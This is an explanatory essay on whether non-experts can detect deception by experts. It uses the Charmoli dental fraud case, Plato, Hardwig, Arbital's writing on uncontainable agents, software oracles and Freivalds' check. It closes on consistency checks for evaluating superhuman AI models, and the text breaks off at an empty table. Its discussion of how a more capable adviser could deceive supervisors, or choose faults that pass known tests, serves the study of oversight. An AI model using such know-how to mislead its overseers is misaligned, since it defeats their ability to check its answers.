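# Can non-experts tell when experts are deceiving them?

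## What it means for an expert to deceive someone who knows less

People rely on dentists, mechanics, lawyers and scientists for answers they could not work out or check themselves, and some of these advisers lie. Whether the people they advise can notice is a question in epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with knowledge, though psychologists and computer scientists have also worked on parts of it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) recounts in *Experts* that Socrates, in Plato's *Charmides*, asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from an impostor. The question has become pressing because many people now take advice on medicine, law and software from AI systems whose answers they cannot check. The developers of these systems face the same difficulty wherever a system knows more than the people who supervise it.

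The case of Scott Charmoli, a licensed dentist in Wisconsin, illustrates most of what the question involves. According to the indictment, as reported in MyJoyOnline's *Dentist found guilty of intentionally damaging patients teeth to make more money*, Charmoli would show patients an X-ray of a healthy tooth, point to a harmless line or spot, and lead them to believe that the tooth was fractured or decayed and needed a crown, a cap that covers the whole tooth. One patient, Todd Tedeschi, agreed to two crowns at once on teeth that were not bothering him, though it seemed excessive to him. "He was the professional," he said. "I just trusted him." Once patients had agreed, Charmoli broke their teeth with his drill and sent insurers pictures of the damage to support his claims for payment, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Federal Jury Finds Grafton Dentist Guilty of Healthcare Fraud and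 False Statements* (2022). A jury convicted him of health care fraud and making false statements, and a judge sentenced him to 54 months in prison.

Charmoli was the expert in this exchange and Tedeschi the non-expert. Philosophers disagree about how to define an expert. Goldman defines experts as people who have more true beliefs in a field, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people, who possess a substantial body of truths by some absolute standard, and who can use what they know to answer new questions. In the later chapter *Experts*, Thomas Grundmann objects that, under definitions of this kind, a man who knew no mathematics would qualify as an expert if he could always ask a friend who was a famous mathematician. Grundmann therefore looks instead at a person's evidence and skill in reasoning from it. For deception, it is enough to compare two people. The expert is the adviser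 who knows or reasons better in the field, and the non-expert is the person who must decide whether to accept the advice. A dentist and an accountant can each be the expert to the other, on teeth and on tax. The capability gap is how far the expert's knowledge and reasoning in the field exceed the non-expert's.

Socrates' false doctor has an expert's reputation without the competence, but Charmoli had both. He could read an X-ray, which presumably helped him pick out a line that would look like a crack to someone who could not read one.

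### Lies, misleading truths, errors and indifference

The most widely accepted definition of lying, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), has four conditions. The speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement need not be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, but believes he is somewhere else. The comrade turns out to be in the cemetery, so by this definition the prisoner lied even though his statement was true.

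Deception means intentionally causing a false belief. A lie is still a lie if the hearer sees through it, but deception has to succeed. An expert can deceive by lying, which is asserting something they believe is false, but they can also deceive with true statements. For example, a dentist could truthfully tell a patient that the X-ray shows a line and that cracked teeth sometimes split, but leave out that this line is not a crack. Philosophers use the word "palter" for a true statement made in order to mislead.

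The insurers in the Wisconsin case fell for something close to a palter. They received accurate pictures of broken teeth and assumed that the pictures showed the teeth before treatment. *Grafton, Wisconsin, Dentist Indicted for Health Care Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2020) explains that prosecutors treated the submission of these images as a false statement, but the falsehood lay in when the pictures were taken, which wasn't visible in them. Dental training would not have helped the insurers much, because even a dentist who read the image perfectly would have seen a tooth that needed a crown. Charmoli's advantage was that he had been in the room, and an expert can have this kind of advantage even over people with the same expertise.

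Suppose a different dentist misreads the X-ray and says "this tooth needs a crown" about the same sound tooth. His statement is as false as Charmoli's, but he believes it, so he has made an honest error. A third dentist recommends a crown for every tooth with an old filling because crowns pay well, and has no opinion on whether this tooth needs one. In *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt calls speech "bullshit" when the speaker does not care whether it is true. On his view, the third dentist is not lying, because a liar must think he knows the truth.

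It is less clear whether the indifferent dentist deceives anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a man who has no belief about whether a bridge is safe and convinces a woman that it is, when in fact it is dangerous. Under the traditional definition of deception, he has not deceived her, because he did not believe that what he told her was false. Under the philosopher Thomas Carson's definition, he has, because it requires only that he did not believe it was true. The patient loses the tooth whether the dentist is lying or indifferent, but the difference matters for catching him. A liar has to fit his falsehood in among the truths around it, as Frankfurt points out, so he is hiding something he knows. The indifferent dentist has no knowledge about the tooth to hide, so a test that looks for hidden knowledge would find none.

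A dentist who tells a patient that her tooth is cracked may be lying, may have misread the X-ray, may not care whether the claim is true, or may be honest and correct. The patient hears the same sentence in each case. Part of her difficulty is the capability gap, since she cannot read the X-ray to check the claim, though a second dentist could. But given only the X-ray and the recommendation, the second dentist could not tell whether the first had lied, because, as Frankfurt observes, whether a statement is a lie depends on the speaker's state of mind.

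### Why it is often rational to rely on experts

Tedeschi believed something without having the evidence for it, which John Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) is often rational. Suppose an expert, A, has evidence for a proposition p, and a layperson, B, has none. B may still have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p, for instance because B knows that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. Hardwig holds that B's belief in p is then rational, even if B has not done the inquiry, could never learn to do it, cannot assess A's evidence, and might not understand it if A laid it out.

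Hardwig argues that if unchecked beliefs were irrational, people would absurdly become less rational as their society learned more, since a complex society knows far more than any one person can check. He also thinks that trying to think everything through independently would defeat its own purpose, because it would leave a person with crude and untested beliefs about most things. Scientists rely on unchecked beliefs too. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

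Hardwig claims that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert are only evidence about the expert, not evidence for what the expert says. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects that claim but agrees that laypeople depend on experts. Goldman objects to Hardwig's later description of the layperson's trust as blind, because a hearer can find out things about a speaker. In his example, a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears someone describe the make and colour of passing cars. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it when he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Goldman's point seems right, and it matters a good deal for what non-experts can hope to do. But they still depend on experts, just as the driver gets all his information about the cars from the speaker while his eyes are closed.

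This dependence makes it possible for A to deceive B. B usually believes A because of A's licence, training and years of practice, which are equally good evidence of competence when A is lying. Tedeschi was right that Charmoli was a professional, but he had no reason to think that Charmoli believed what he was saying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust, trusting someone requires being able to rely on their competence and also being vulnerable to betrayal, and a diploma is evidence only of competence.

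Hardwig was aware of the problem. He writes that a layperson might spot a few quacks by asking the right questions, but only the more obvious ones, and that a patient would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion about a doctor. The layperson may raise objections, but the expert or the expert's colleagues must then decide whether they are any good. Hardwig thinks that a rational layperson may have to accept their ruling even when the objection still seems good to him. This is sensible if the dentist is honest, but it would have let Charmoli rule on an accusation against himself.

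Hardwig allows that a layperson can rationally refuse to defer to an expert on the ground that the expert is biased, lying, or covering for colleagues. He adds that such charges matter less among experts, who can test one another's arguments and so will detect bad faith. Laypeople therefore have the greatest need to know about an expert's bad faith, but they cannot discover it by examining the argument. They can consult other experts, but then they depend on those experts.

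Experts also probably do not detect bad faith as reliably as this suggests. Hardwig himself says that scientists do not repeat one another's experiments unless the experiment is important and seems fishy. He says that researchers are horrified when a fraud comes to light partly because they have to admit how much of their own work depends on work they have not verified.

### Four questions about the same tooth

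"Can non-experts tell when experts are deceiving them?" can mean at least four things:

- Could I have predicted this lie?
- Can I see that the answer is wrong?
- Can I tell who is lying?
- Can I avoid the harm?

Suppose Charmoli has just told a patient that her molar is cracked. To predict which line on the X-ray he would call a crack, she would have needed to read it about as well as he did, and few patients would have imagined a dentist who breaks teeth on purpose. But if she remembers that a previous dentist showed her the same line six years ago, and the tooth has given no trouble since, she has some reason to doubt that the line is a new fracture, even though she still cannot read an X-ray and would not have guessed what Charmoli was going to say.

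Her doubt does not tell her who is lying, or whether anyone is. Charmoli might have misread the image, or the previous dentist might have missed something. Some of the evidence at Charmoli's trial had the opposite strength and weakness. It showed that he had performed more than 700 crowns in every year from 2015 to 2019, and that from 2016 on he ranked at or above the 95th percentile of Wisconsin dentists, in data from one insurer. An insurance executive testified that dentists in the state install fewer than six crowns per 100 patients on average, according to Becker's Dental's *Wisconsin dentist found guilty of intentionally damaging patients' teeth*. Anyone can compare numbers like these without looking into a mouth. They cast suspicion on a dentist but cannot settle whether a particular tooth needed its crown. Even the suspicion has limits, since about one dentist in twenty must fall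 in the top five percent however honest they all are. (How often ordinary dentists recommend needless work is a matter for field studies, and Charmoli was plainly an extreme case.)

Avoiding the harm is different from detecting the deception. A patient who always waited a few months before allowing work on a painless tooth might have escaped Charmoli's drill without forming an opinion about his honesty, but the same rule would delay her treatment when an honest dentist had found a real crack. Doubt does not guarantee safety. Tedeschi thought that two crowns seemed excessive and went ahead anyway. At the sentencing, Judge Lynn Adelman described Charmoli as "badgering" and "shaming" his victims, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Grafton Dentist Sentenced to 54 months' imprisonment* (2022), and a patient under that sort of pressure may give in while still unconvinced.

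### Hit rate and false-alarm rate

Measuring how well someone detects lies takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of lies the person flags as lies, and the false-alarm rate is the share of truths the person flags as lies.

In an invented example, dentists make 100 recommendations, of which 10 are lies and 90 are true. A patient who distrusts every dentist flags all 100, so her hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100 percent. She learns nothing about which recommendations are lies, because she would have flagged each one whatever the state of the tooth. If she acts on her suspicions, she also goes without 90 treatments she needed. For a patient who trusts every dentist, both rates are zero, and she also learns nothing about which recommendations are lies.

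How much a flag tells anyone depends on the ratio of the two rates. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

odds of a lie after a flag = odds of a lie before it × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

For the patient who distrusts everyone, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 10 to 90. If another patient has a hit rate of 60 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, she flags 6 of the 10 lies and 9 of the 90 truths. Her ratio is 6, and the odds that a flagged recommendation is a lie rise to 6 to 9, a probability of 40 percent, up from 10 percent. Most of the recommendations she flags are still true, because lies were rare to begin with.

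Honest errors are neither lies nor truths, so neither rate includes them. How to count them depends on what the patient wants to know. She should flag a misread X-ray along with the lies if she wants to know whether the answer is wrong, but if she wants to know who is lying, flagging it is a mistake that could damage an honest dentist's reputation.

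## Predicting an answer and recognising that it is wrong

There is an argument that a non-expert's suspicions must always be worthless, like those of the patient who distrusts every dentist. It has four steps:

1. The expert knows more about the field than I do.
2. So I cannot predict the expert's answers.
3. What I cannot predict, I cannot judge.
4. So I cannot detect the expert's lies.

Judging an answer here means hearing it and then telling, with better than chance accuracy, whether it is true. A patient without that ability would be no more likely to accept a true answer than a false one.

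The first premise is true more or less by definition. The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a lie can be exposed without anyone judging its content. A patient who overhears her dentist joking about drilling healthy teeth can discover the lie without reading the X-ray. Usually, though, she has little to go on except the dentist's answer, so detecting a lie depends largely on whether she can judge that answer.

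The premise that I cannot judge what I cannot predict is false as it stands. Suppose a locksmith tells a customer that the four-digit combination of her old safe is 4071. She had one chance in 10,000 of guessing the number he would give, but she can try it in a few seconds. If the safe stays shut, the number is wrong (or the lock is broken), and she can see this without knowing the right number.

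Few experts' answers can be tested as directly as a safe's combination, however. Hardwig had ordinary medicine in mind when he remarked that a patient would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion about a doctor, which is close to the third premise. This raises the questions of when the premise holds and whether that depends on being able to predict the answer.

### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

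The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write something like a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes Vinge's recollection of the letter and draws a general rule from the difficulty, which it calls Vinge's principle: one cannot predict exactly what a more capable agent will do in a field, or one would be as capable there. (Arbital is a reference site on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of its articles on the subject.)

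IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. So to build a program that played better than they did, its programmers had to give up the ability to predict its moves. They still knew that it would try to win, and they could be more confident about the result of its moves than about the moves themselves.

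This supports the second premise, but only in a limited form. A patient can predict much of her dentist's advice, such as that she should floss, but she can't predict all of it exactly. The principle also fails in very simple fields. A perfect player of tic-tac-toe can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, because people can play it perfectly too. Being unpredictable also doesn't make an agent more capable. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a program can surprise people by searching among options that they find hard to think about, while being worse than they are overall. A patient therefore can't infer from surprising advice that her dentist is good.

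Yudkowsky then asks what someone facing Deep Blue can know without predicting its moves. Suppose that before each of its turns she writes down a probability for every legal move. Even a poor player can do this without systematic error. If there are 20 legal moves and she gives each of them 5 percent, then moves she rates at 5 percent will turn up 5 percent of the time. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks each move by a lottery with the probabilities she wrote down for Deep Blue. On any single turn, she has the same expectations about both opponents' moves, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and not to RandomBlue.

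According to Arbital, her beliefs about the moves can be the same while her beliefs about the game differ because her computing power is limited. She cannot work through all the sequences of moves that might follow from her probabilities, so the probabilities do not contain everything she believes about how the game will go. In particular, they leave out what she knows about how Deep Blue chooses its moves.

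The difference shows up when an opponent plays a move that she thought unlikely. Deep Blue estimates how good each legal move is for winning and plays the one with the highest estimate. If EU[m] is its estimate for a move m, then playing z shows that

EU[z] > EU[y] for every other legal move y

Suppose a chess player is facing Deep Blue, and it plays z, a move she had thought was poor. Deep Blue most likely found something good about z that she missed, so she should now expect the game to go worse for her than she did before. If her opponent is instead RandomBlue, which picks its moves by lottery, z is probably a bad move and her prospects have improved.

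She has therefore judged a move she could not predict, and her judgement depended on which opponent played it. To do this, she had to know what Deep Blue was trying to achieve and that it was good at it. A non-expert may know that an adviser is skilled, but she is unsure of the adviser's aim. When a skilled dentist recommends a crown on a tooth that feels fine, the patient is equally surprised whether the dentist is honest or wants the fee. If the dentist is honest, the recommendation is some reason to think the tooth is worse than it feels, but if the dentist wants the fee, it is a reason to think the crown is good for the dentist.

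An expert's skill can even keep non-experts from recognising a lie. When a much stronger player seems to make a mistake, the sensible guess is usually that the onlooker has missed something. A patient who reasons this way about her dentist will dismiss her own sound objection.

### Can only a doctor test a doctor?

An ancient version of the third premise appears in Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927). Critias, discussing the virtue of temperance with Socrates, has defined it as a "science of science", a knowledge of knowledge itself and of its absence. If it enabled people to tell who knew what, they could hand every task to someone who understood it, and households and cities would run without error.

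Socrates argues that a person who knew only about knowledge could not tell a true doctor from a false one. Medicine is knowledge of health and disease, and such a person could tell at most that a doctor knew something, not that what he knew was health. To find out whether a man is a doctor, one has to examine whether what he says about health and disease is true and whether what he does about them is right. Critias agrees that nobody could judge either without knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that only a doctor can distinguish a true doctor from a false one, and that in general craftsmen can recognise only others who practise the same craft.

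The important step is Critias's reply, "No, indeed", and Plato has him give no reason for it. The reply does not seem right about everything a doctor says. If a doctor tells a patient that he will certainly be dead by morning, and the patient is still alive then, the patient knows that the doctor was wrong.

The conclusion is also a problem for Socrates. In Plato's dialogues he often questions people who claim to know something and shows that they don't, while insisting that he doesn't know it either. In the *Laches*, for example, he tests two generals on what courage requires and finds their knowledge inadequate. If only someone who has mastered a subject can tell who knows it, he isn't entitled to that judgment.

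One could reply that he is testing for something he can recognise without knowing the subject. Lane (2024), in *Experts in Politics*, describes his method as a test for self-contradiction. If someone cannot keep defending an account of her own subject once it is clear that the account conflicts with other things she accepts, she is probably not an expert. Noticing that two statements conflict requires attention and some logic, but no knowledge of medicine.

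How much this helps depends on what counts as expertise. Brown reports in *Socratic Methods* that Brickhouse and Smith find seven requirements for expertise in Socrates' remarks about cobblers, doctors and horse trainers. Among other things, experts make no errors in their craft, can explain what they do, and can teach it. By this strict standard, a single contradiction about the craft shows that the speaker is not an expert, so it is much easier to find out that someone lacks expertise than to confirm that they have it.

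Brown also separates skill in examining people from knowledge of the subject they are examined on, so Socrates could be an expert examiner on many subjects without being an expert in any of them. He accepts that this commits Socrates to the view that a person can know whether someone else knows a thing without knowing it themselves, and he thinks the puzzles in the *Charmides* can be overcome. He concedes that Plato never shows anyone questioning Socrates about how he examines people. Henry (2023) goes further in *Socrates the Expert*, arguing that Socrates is an expert in recognising experts and that we can recover his procedure from the dialogues.

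Other replies consider more kinds of evidence. Lane adapts a list of Socrates' criteria for recognising experts from LaBarge's *Socrates and the Recognition of Experts* (1997). The criteria include agreement with other experts, a record of success and arguments that one can test. But Lane notes that Plato's Socrates sometimes insists that only other experts can apply such criteria, which brings back the original difficulty.

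Even if the contradiction test works, it is less clear what it proves. A dentist tells a patient that her tooth is cracked, and later that a cracked tooth always hurts when one bites on it. She bites, and it doesn't hurt. The two statements and her experience cannot all be right, but the dentist can give up the claim about pain and still maintain that the tooth is cracked. Scholars disagree about what Socrates tries to prove when he exposes a contradiction. According to *Socratic philosophizing* (2020), Gregory Vlastos holds that Socrates tries to refute the particular moral thesis that someone has put forward. Hugh Benson holds that he tries to refute the person's claim to have knowledge, by exposing an inconsistency among several beliefs. Benson's reading requires the method to prove less, and it seems to match what an inconsistency can establish. On that reading, the test can count against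 the dentist's claim to knowledge, but it can't tell the patient whether her tooth is cracked.

The test also gives false alarms. The generals who fail it in the *Laches* were real generals, and presumably many people who can do a job well would contradict themselves if Socrates questioned them about it. The test is probably worst at catching competent liars. An impostor has to improvise about a whole subject, whereas Charmoli could answer every general question about teeth truthfully and lie only about the tooth in front of him.

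Aristotle rejects the idea that only a doctor's peers can judge him. On Lane's reading of his *Politics*, ordinary practitioners and people with a general education in medicine can judge even the most expert doctor. She compares them to a judge at a gymnastics competition who was never as good as the gymnasts. This is plausible, and it means that people can judge an expert without being as capable as the expert. But Aristotle's judges all have some medical training, so he has not shown what a person with no training can do.

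### Meno's paradox

Plato raises a related puzzle in the *Meno*, which Lamb translated in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2* (1924). Socrates says he has no idea what virtue is but would like to look for it. Meno asks how he can look for something when he doesn't know what it is. Even if he came upon it, Meno asks, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?" Socrates turns this into the dilemma that people cannot inquire into what they know, because they already know it, or into what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

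The puzzle applies to anyone who consults an expert. She asks because she does not know the answer, so it may seem that she could not recognise the right answer or notice a wrong one.

Socrates replies that the soul is immortal and has already learned everything, so what people call learning is really remembering. His demonstration is more useful than the doctrine. He calls over a boy from Meno's household and draws a square with sides of two feet and an area of four square feet. He asks how long the sides of a square must be for its area to be eight square feet. The boy says they must be twice as long, or four feet. Socrates draws that square, and the boy sees that its area is sixteen. The boy then tries three feet, gets nine, and admits that he does not know.

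At that point the boy has correctly rejected two answers and still has no idea what the right one is. It is √8 feet (about 2.83), the length of the first square's diagonal. He can reject the wrong answers because the question states a condition that any answer must meet, an area of eight square feet, and he can count. Meno's puzzle confuses knowing the answer with knowing what condition it must meet. The boy has a partial oracle, a test that can show an answer is wrong without supplying the right one.

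The boy also had help from Socrates, who says that he is only asking questions but knew the geometry and chose which squares to draw. A dishonest teacher could have praised the first answer and changed the subject. But once the four-foot square was in the sand, the boy could count its parts himself instead of taking Socrates' word for the total. Meno's question about virtue is harder, partly because he has nothing like the eight square feet to check an answer against. A patient who asks whether she needs a crown is somewhere in between. She knows she wants a tooth that lasts and doesn't hurt, but she can't check today whether the crown will give her that or whether the tooth would be fine without it.

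### Not thinking of it, and not recognising it

Yudkowsky names two conditions that the sceptical argument treats as one. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* briefly defines an agent as cognitively uncontainable when others cannot effectively imagine or search through its options, so it can do things they did not think of. An agent is strongly uncontainable when others do not know all the rules of the field and might not recognise its solution even if told about it in advance.

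Charmoli's scheme was uncontainable for most of his patients, but it was not strongly uncontainable, because a jury of non-dentists could follow it once prosecutors described it.

An air conditioner illustrates the stronger condition. Someone in the Middle Ages who was asked how people might one day cool their houses could make sensible suggestions, such as building somewhere colder or running water from a stream through the living room, but he would not suggest an air conditioner. Even if he were given an exact blueprint, he would not expect it to work until he learned how pressure relates to temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor. This makes the air conditioner strongly uncontainable for him under the definition given on the forum LessWrong. People in the Middle Ages belonged to the same species as people today, so a difference in knowledge is enough to produce the effect,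 and human experts can have that kind of advantage over their clients.

Arbital specifies that the medieval reader sees the sketch "without running the air conditioner or explaining how it worked." If he ran the machine and felt the room get cooler, he would have good reason to believe that it works, although he would know no more about pressure than before.

When the person selling the blueprint may be lying, running the machine is a better test than having him explain it. The reader would have to trust the seller about the laws of physics, and a swindler could explain a machine that did nothing just as fluently. Running the machine requires less trust, though still some, since a swindler could hide a block of ice in the box. The reader also learns only what he can feel, which is whether the room gets cooler. Nobody could have learned from sitting in a cool room that the refrigerants in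 many twentieth-century machines damaged the ozone layer.

Yudkowsky's definition concerns good solutions that look worthless, whereas a person who fears deception is worried about being taken in by worthless ones. Both mistakes come from the same ignorance. Suppose the medieval reader had ten blueprints, five for working air conditioners and five that were nonsense. He would not learn which were which by rejecting them all, and he might do no better by believing the ones with neat drawings. He could begin to tell them apart once he was able to switch on the machines they describe.

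A person can sometimes reject a design without running it. One argument against strong uncontainability, as LessWrong sets it out, is that people understand some fields well enough to know the limits of what anyone can do in them. Chemists know that no agent can turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, so someone who knows this can dismiss an alchemist's recipe without checking its steps. Human psychology, by contrast, has many unknown pathways, and past tricks have often surprised people. A lying expert needs to know about people as well as his subject, and his client may not recognise how he is persuading her.

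### A blunder, a weak move and a slow poison

Three invented cases show how much predicting an answer can differ from recognising that it is wrong. In each, the adviser knows much more than the woman he advises, and she could not have predicted his answer.

In the first, a strong chess player tells a beginner to move her rook off the back row to win a pawn. Her king is shut in behind its own pawns. If she follows the advice, the opponent's rook can move to her back row and give check. Her only legal reply is to block with her knight. The rook then takes the knight, which is checkmate. She can verify this using only the rules, by playing out the moves on the board without losing the game. Someone may have to point out the rook check to her, but that person need not be trustworthy, because she can verify that it works.

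It helps that the line ends in checkmate, because no later move can change the result. If it ended with the loss of her queen, the adviser could reply that she would win it back later, and she would have to take that seriously because he sees further ahead than she does.

In the second case, the adviser recommends a trade of pieces that slightly weakens the beginner's position for the rest of the game. There is no short refutation, so a master who tried to explain the mistake would have to talk about weak squares and long endgames, and the beginner could not tell that explanation from a plausible false one. She would not learn much from playing the move either, because if she lost forty moves later, the most likely reason would be her own mistakes.

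Even without expertise, she could detect the effect of the bad advice by counting wins, but she would need far more games than the one she is playing. Suppose the move lowers a player's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50 to 45 percent, ignoring draws. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, she would need about 1,560 games with the move and as many without it. She cannot play that many herself, but two copies of a chess program could.

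In the last case, a doctor tells a patient that a drug is safe, although he knows that it damages some patients' kidneys ten years later. She cannot evaluate the pharmacology. She can try the drug, but this makes matters worse, because it relieves her pain within a week, as the doctor said it would, and she trusts him more.

Even if she were willing to wait ten years, her own health would not show her whether the drug causes the kidney disease. Say that 2 percent of similar people develop the disease without the drug and 4 percent with it. If she takes the drug and falls ill, there is about an even chance that she would have been healthy without it. A comparison of large groups could reveal the harm, and she could understand the result, but she could not make that comparison by watching her own body.

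### What the third premise would need

The premise might hold in what Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls cognitive islands, which are fields where only experts can evaluate experts. A field is an island if non-experts have no test of expertise they can use, and the field has no links to another field that does have such a test. Car repair is not an island, because anyone can tell whether the car starts. Particle physics probably isn't one either. Outsiders can't tell good particle physics from bad, but nuclear engineers depend on it, and anyone can see that reactors run. Nguyen thinks the most likely islands are morality and art.

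Nguyen, however, is asking how to find experts, and an expert who lies passes any test of expertise. Even in a field that non-experts can easily test, some answers can get past the tests. Patients notice when medicine relieves their pain, for example, but they would notice the same relief from the slow poison.

The conditions therefore have to apply to the particular answer, not to the field. A non-expert is unable to judge an answer only if it meets three conditions. First, she cannot see anything wrong with it even when someone points out the flaw. Second, acting on it produces no result that she could observe in time and trace back to the advice. Third, nobody else she has good reason to trust could test it for her, and there is no body of results she could consult. The rook move fails the first condition. The weak trade and the slow poison come much closer to meeting all three, and she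 can judge them only if someone runs the thousands of games or follows the large groups of patients.

Even this is not enough to establish the sceptic's claim that the non-expert can judge none of the answers she cannot predict. The conditions would have to hold for all of those answers, and one safe that stays shut is a counterexample. The sceptic could make the weaker claim that the non-expert cannot judge many of them. That is surely true, but it implies only that she will miss many lies.

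None of the conditions involves prediction, either. If a dentist recommends a crown to every patient, his patients can predict his advice perfectly, but that doesn't help them know whether their teeth are cracked.

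## Knowing that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one

Programmers are often in the same position as Meno's boy, who could reject an answer without having the right one. In *On Testing Non-testable Programs* (1982), the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker considered programs whose correct output nobody knows. The usual way to test a program is to run it and compare its output with the correct one, but people write many programs because they don't have the answer. Even so, Weyuker observed, the tester often has what she called a partial oracle. (Software testers use the word "oracle" for any procedure that tells correct outputs from incorrect ones.)

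Suppose a program adds up the assets of a large oil company. If it prints $300, an accountant knows the total is wrong, even though she doesn't know the right one. But she can't tell whether a total in the tens of billions is right, because the program might have left out a refinery.

Trigonometry gives two more examples. The cosine of a real number always lies between −1 and 1, so a program that gives a cosine of 4.2 is wrong. The other example compares two outputs, and Just and Schweiggert use it to introduce the idea in *Automating Unit and Integration Testing with Partial Oracles*. For every x,

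sin(−x) = −sin(x)

If a program gives 0.48 as the sine of 0.5 and −0.47 as the sine of −0.5, a tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the sine of 0.5. In this kind of check, called a metamorphic test, the tester changes the input in a known way and checks whether the output changes as it should.

### What a passed test leaves open

A program that fails one of these tests is certainly wrong, but a program that passes may be wrong too. For example, a program that returned exactly half the true sine would pass on every input, because its outputs would always lie between −1 and 1 and its output for −x would always be minus its output for x.

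The tests check conditions that every correct answer meets, but many false answers meet them too. In their survey *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts every correct output, and sound if every output it accepts is correct. The sine test is complete but not sound. It never rejects a correct output, but it catches only some kinds of error.

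Just and Schweiggert measured this on software that encodes images in the JPEG 2000 format. They planted faults in part of the encoder, for example by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, and ran five metamorphic tests to detect them. One test swapped the rows and columns of an image and checked that the output was swapped in the same way. It caught 91 percent of 1,977 faults in individual calculations, but only 58 percent of 206 faults in how the parts of the program fitted together. Together, the five tests caught 96 percent of the first group and 97 percent of the second. These figures are somewhat inflated, because many of the planted faults made the program crash, and the study counted a crash as a catch.

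Even so, 77 faults got past all five tests. A tool generated the faults mechanically, so they were more or less accidental, and 77 is a small number for accidental faults. It would be less reassuring if someone who knew the tests wanted to put a fault in the encoder, because he could pick one of the 77.

### A test that gives growing assurance

Some tests do better than this. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a way to check the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers, without multiplying them. Suppose an expert claims that the product of

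A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

is C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. Three of the entries are right, but the last should be 3×6 + 4×8 = 50. The person checking the claim doesn't know that. She tosses a coin twice to choose a vector r of two numbers, each of them 0 or 1. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares what she gets with C times r. If C really is the product, the two must agree, because A(Br) = (AB)r.

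| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error exposed |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error exposed |

Two of the four vectors expose the error, so she has an even chance of finding it in one round. Her chance is at least that high for matrices of any size, wherever the error lies. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry d. The check passes only if every entry of Dr is zero. Take the row of D that contains d, and suppose she has tossed the coin for every number in r except the one that multiplies d. If that last number is 0, the row gives some sum s, and if it is 1, the row gives s + d. These cannot both be zero, so at least one outcome of the last toss exposes the error.

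A wrong product therefore survives one round with probability at most 1/2, and 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1/2²⁰, less than one in a million. If the checker initially put the odds that the product was wrong at 9 to 1, Bayes' theorem would lower them to about 1 in 100,000 after the product passed all 20 rounds. Multiplying two matrices with a thousand rows and columns by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while a round of checking takes about three million.

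Repeating the sine test on more numbers gives no such guarantee, because a program that always returns half the true sine passes every time. In Freivalds' check, every false product fails for at least half of the possible vectors r, so a liar can't find one that passes more than half the time. This works only if he must state the product before the coins are tossed. If he knew the checker would use only (1, 0), he could write anything in the second column.

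Interactive proofs, in which the checker also questions the expert, extend this kind of assurance to much harder mathematical claims. But nobody has a similar procedure for most advice. A dental patient can't generate random questions about her molar and count on any false diagnosis to fail half of them. She can only check whether the diagnosis meets certain conditions, which a false diagnosis might also meet.

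### Consistency checks on AI systems

Researchers have used consistency conditions to test AI systems that are more capable than their examiners, or whose answers nobody can grade yet. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) set out the approach in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. If a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, for example, it should give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts must be wrong, though the examiner can't tell which and may know little about football.

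Researchers first looked for contradictory ratings in chess, which computers play far better than people. The chess program Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. When a position has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing about the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, it changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. Letting the program search eight times as many positions before giving a rating reduced these failures by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. When the researchers searched deliberately for positions with contradictory ratings, they found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

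In one position from a master-level game, the chess engine Leela recommended a rook move for Black and put Black's chance of winning at 68 percent. After the move was played, Leela's estimate fell to 0, because the move let White force checkmate. A beginner couldn't have found a better move, but she could have seen that the two estimates contradicted each other.

Fluri and colleagues used four conditions to test forecasts by two language models that were current in 2023. The table gives the share of questions on which each model's answers broke each condition by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

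| Condition | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
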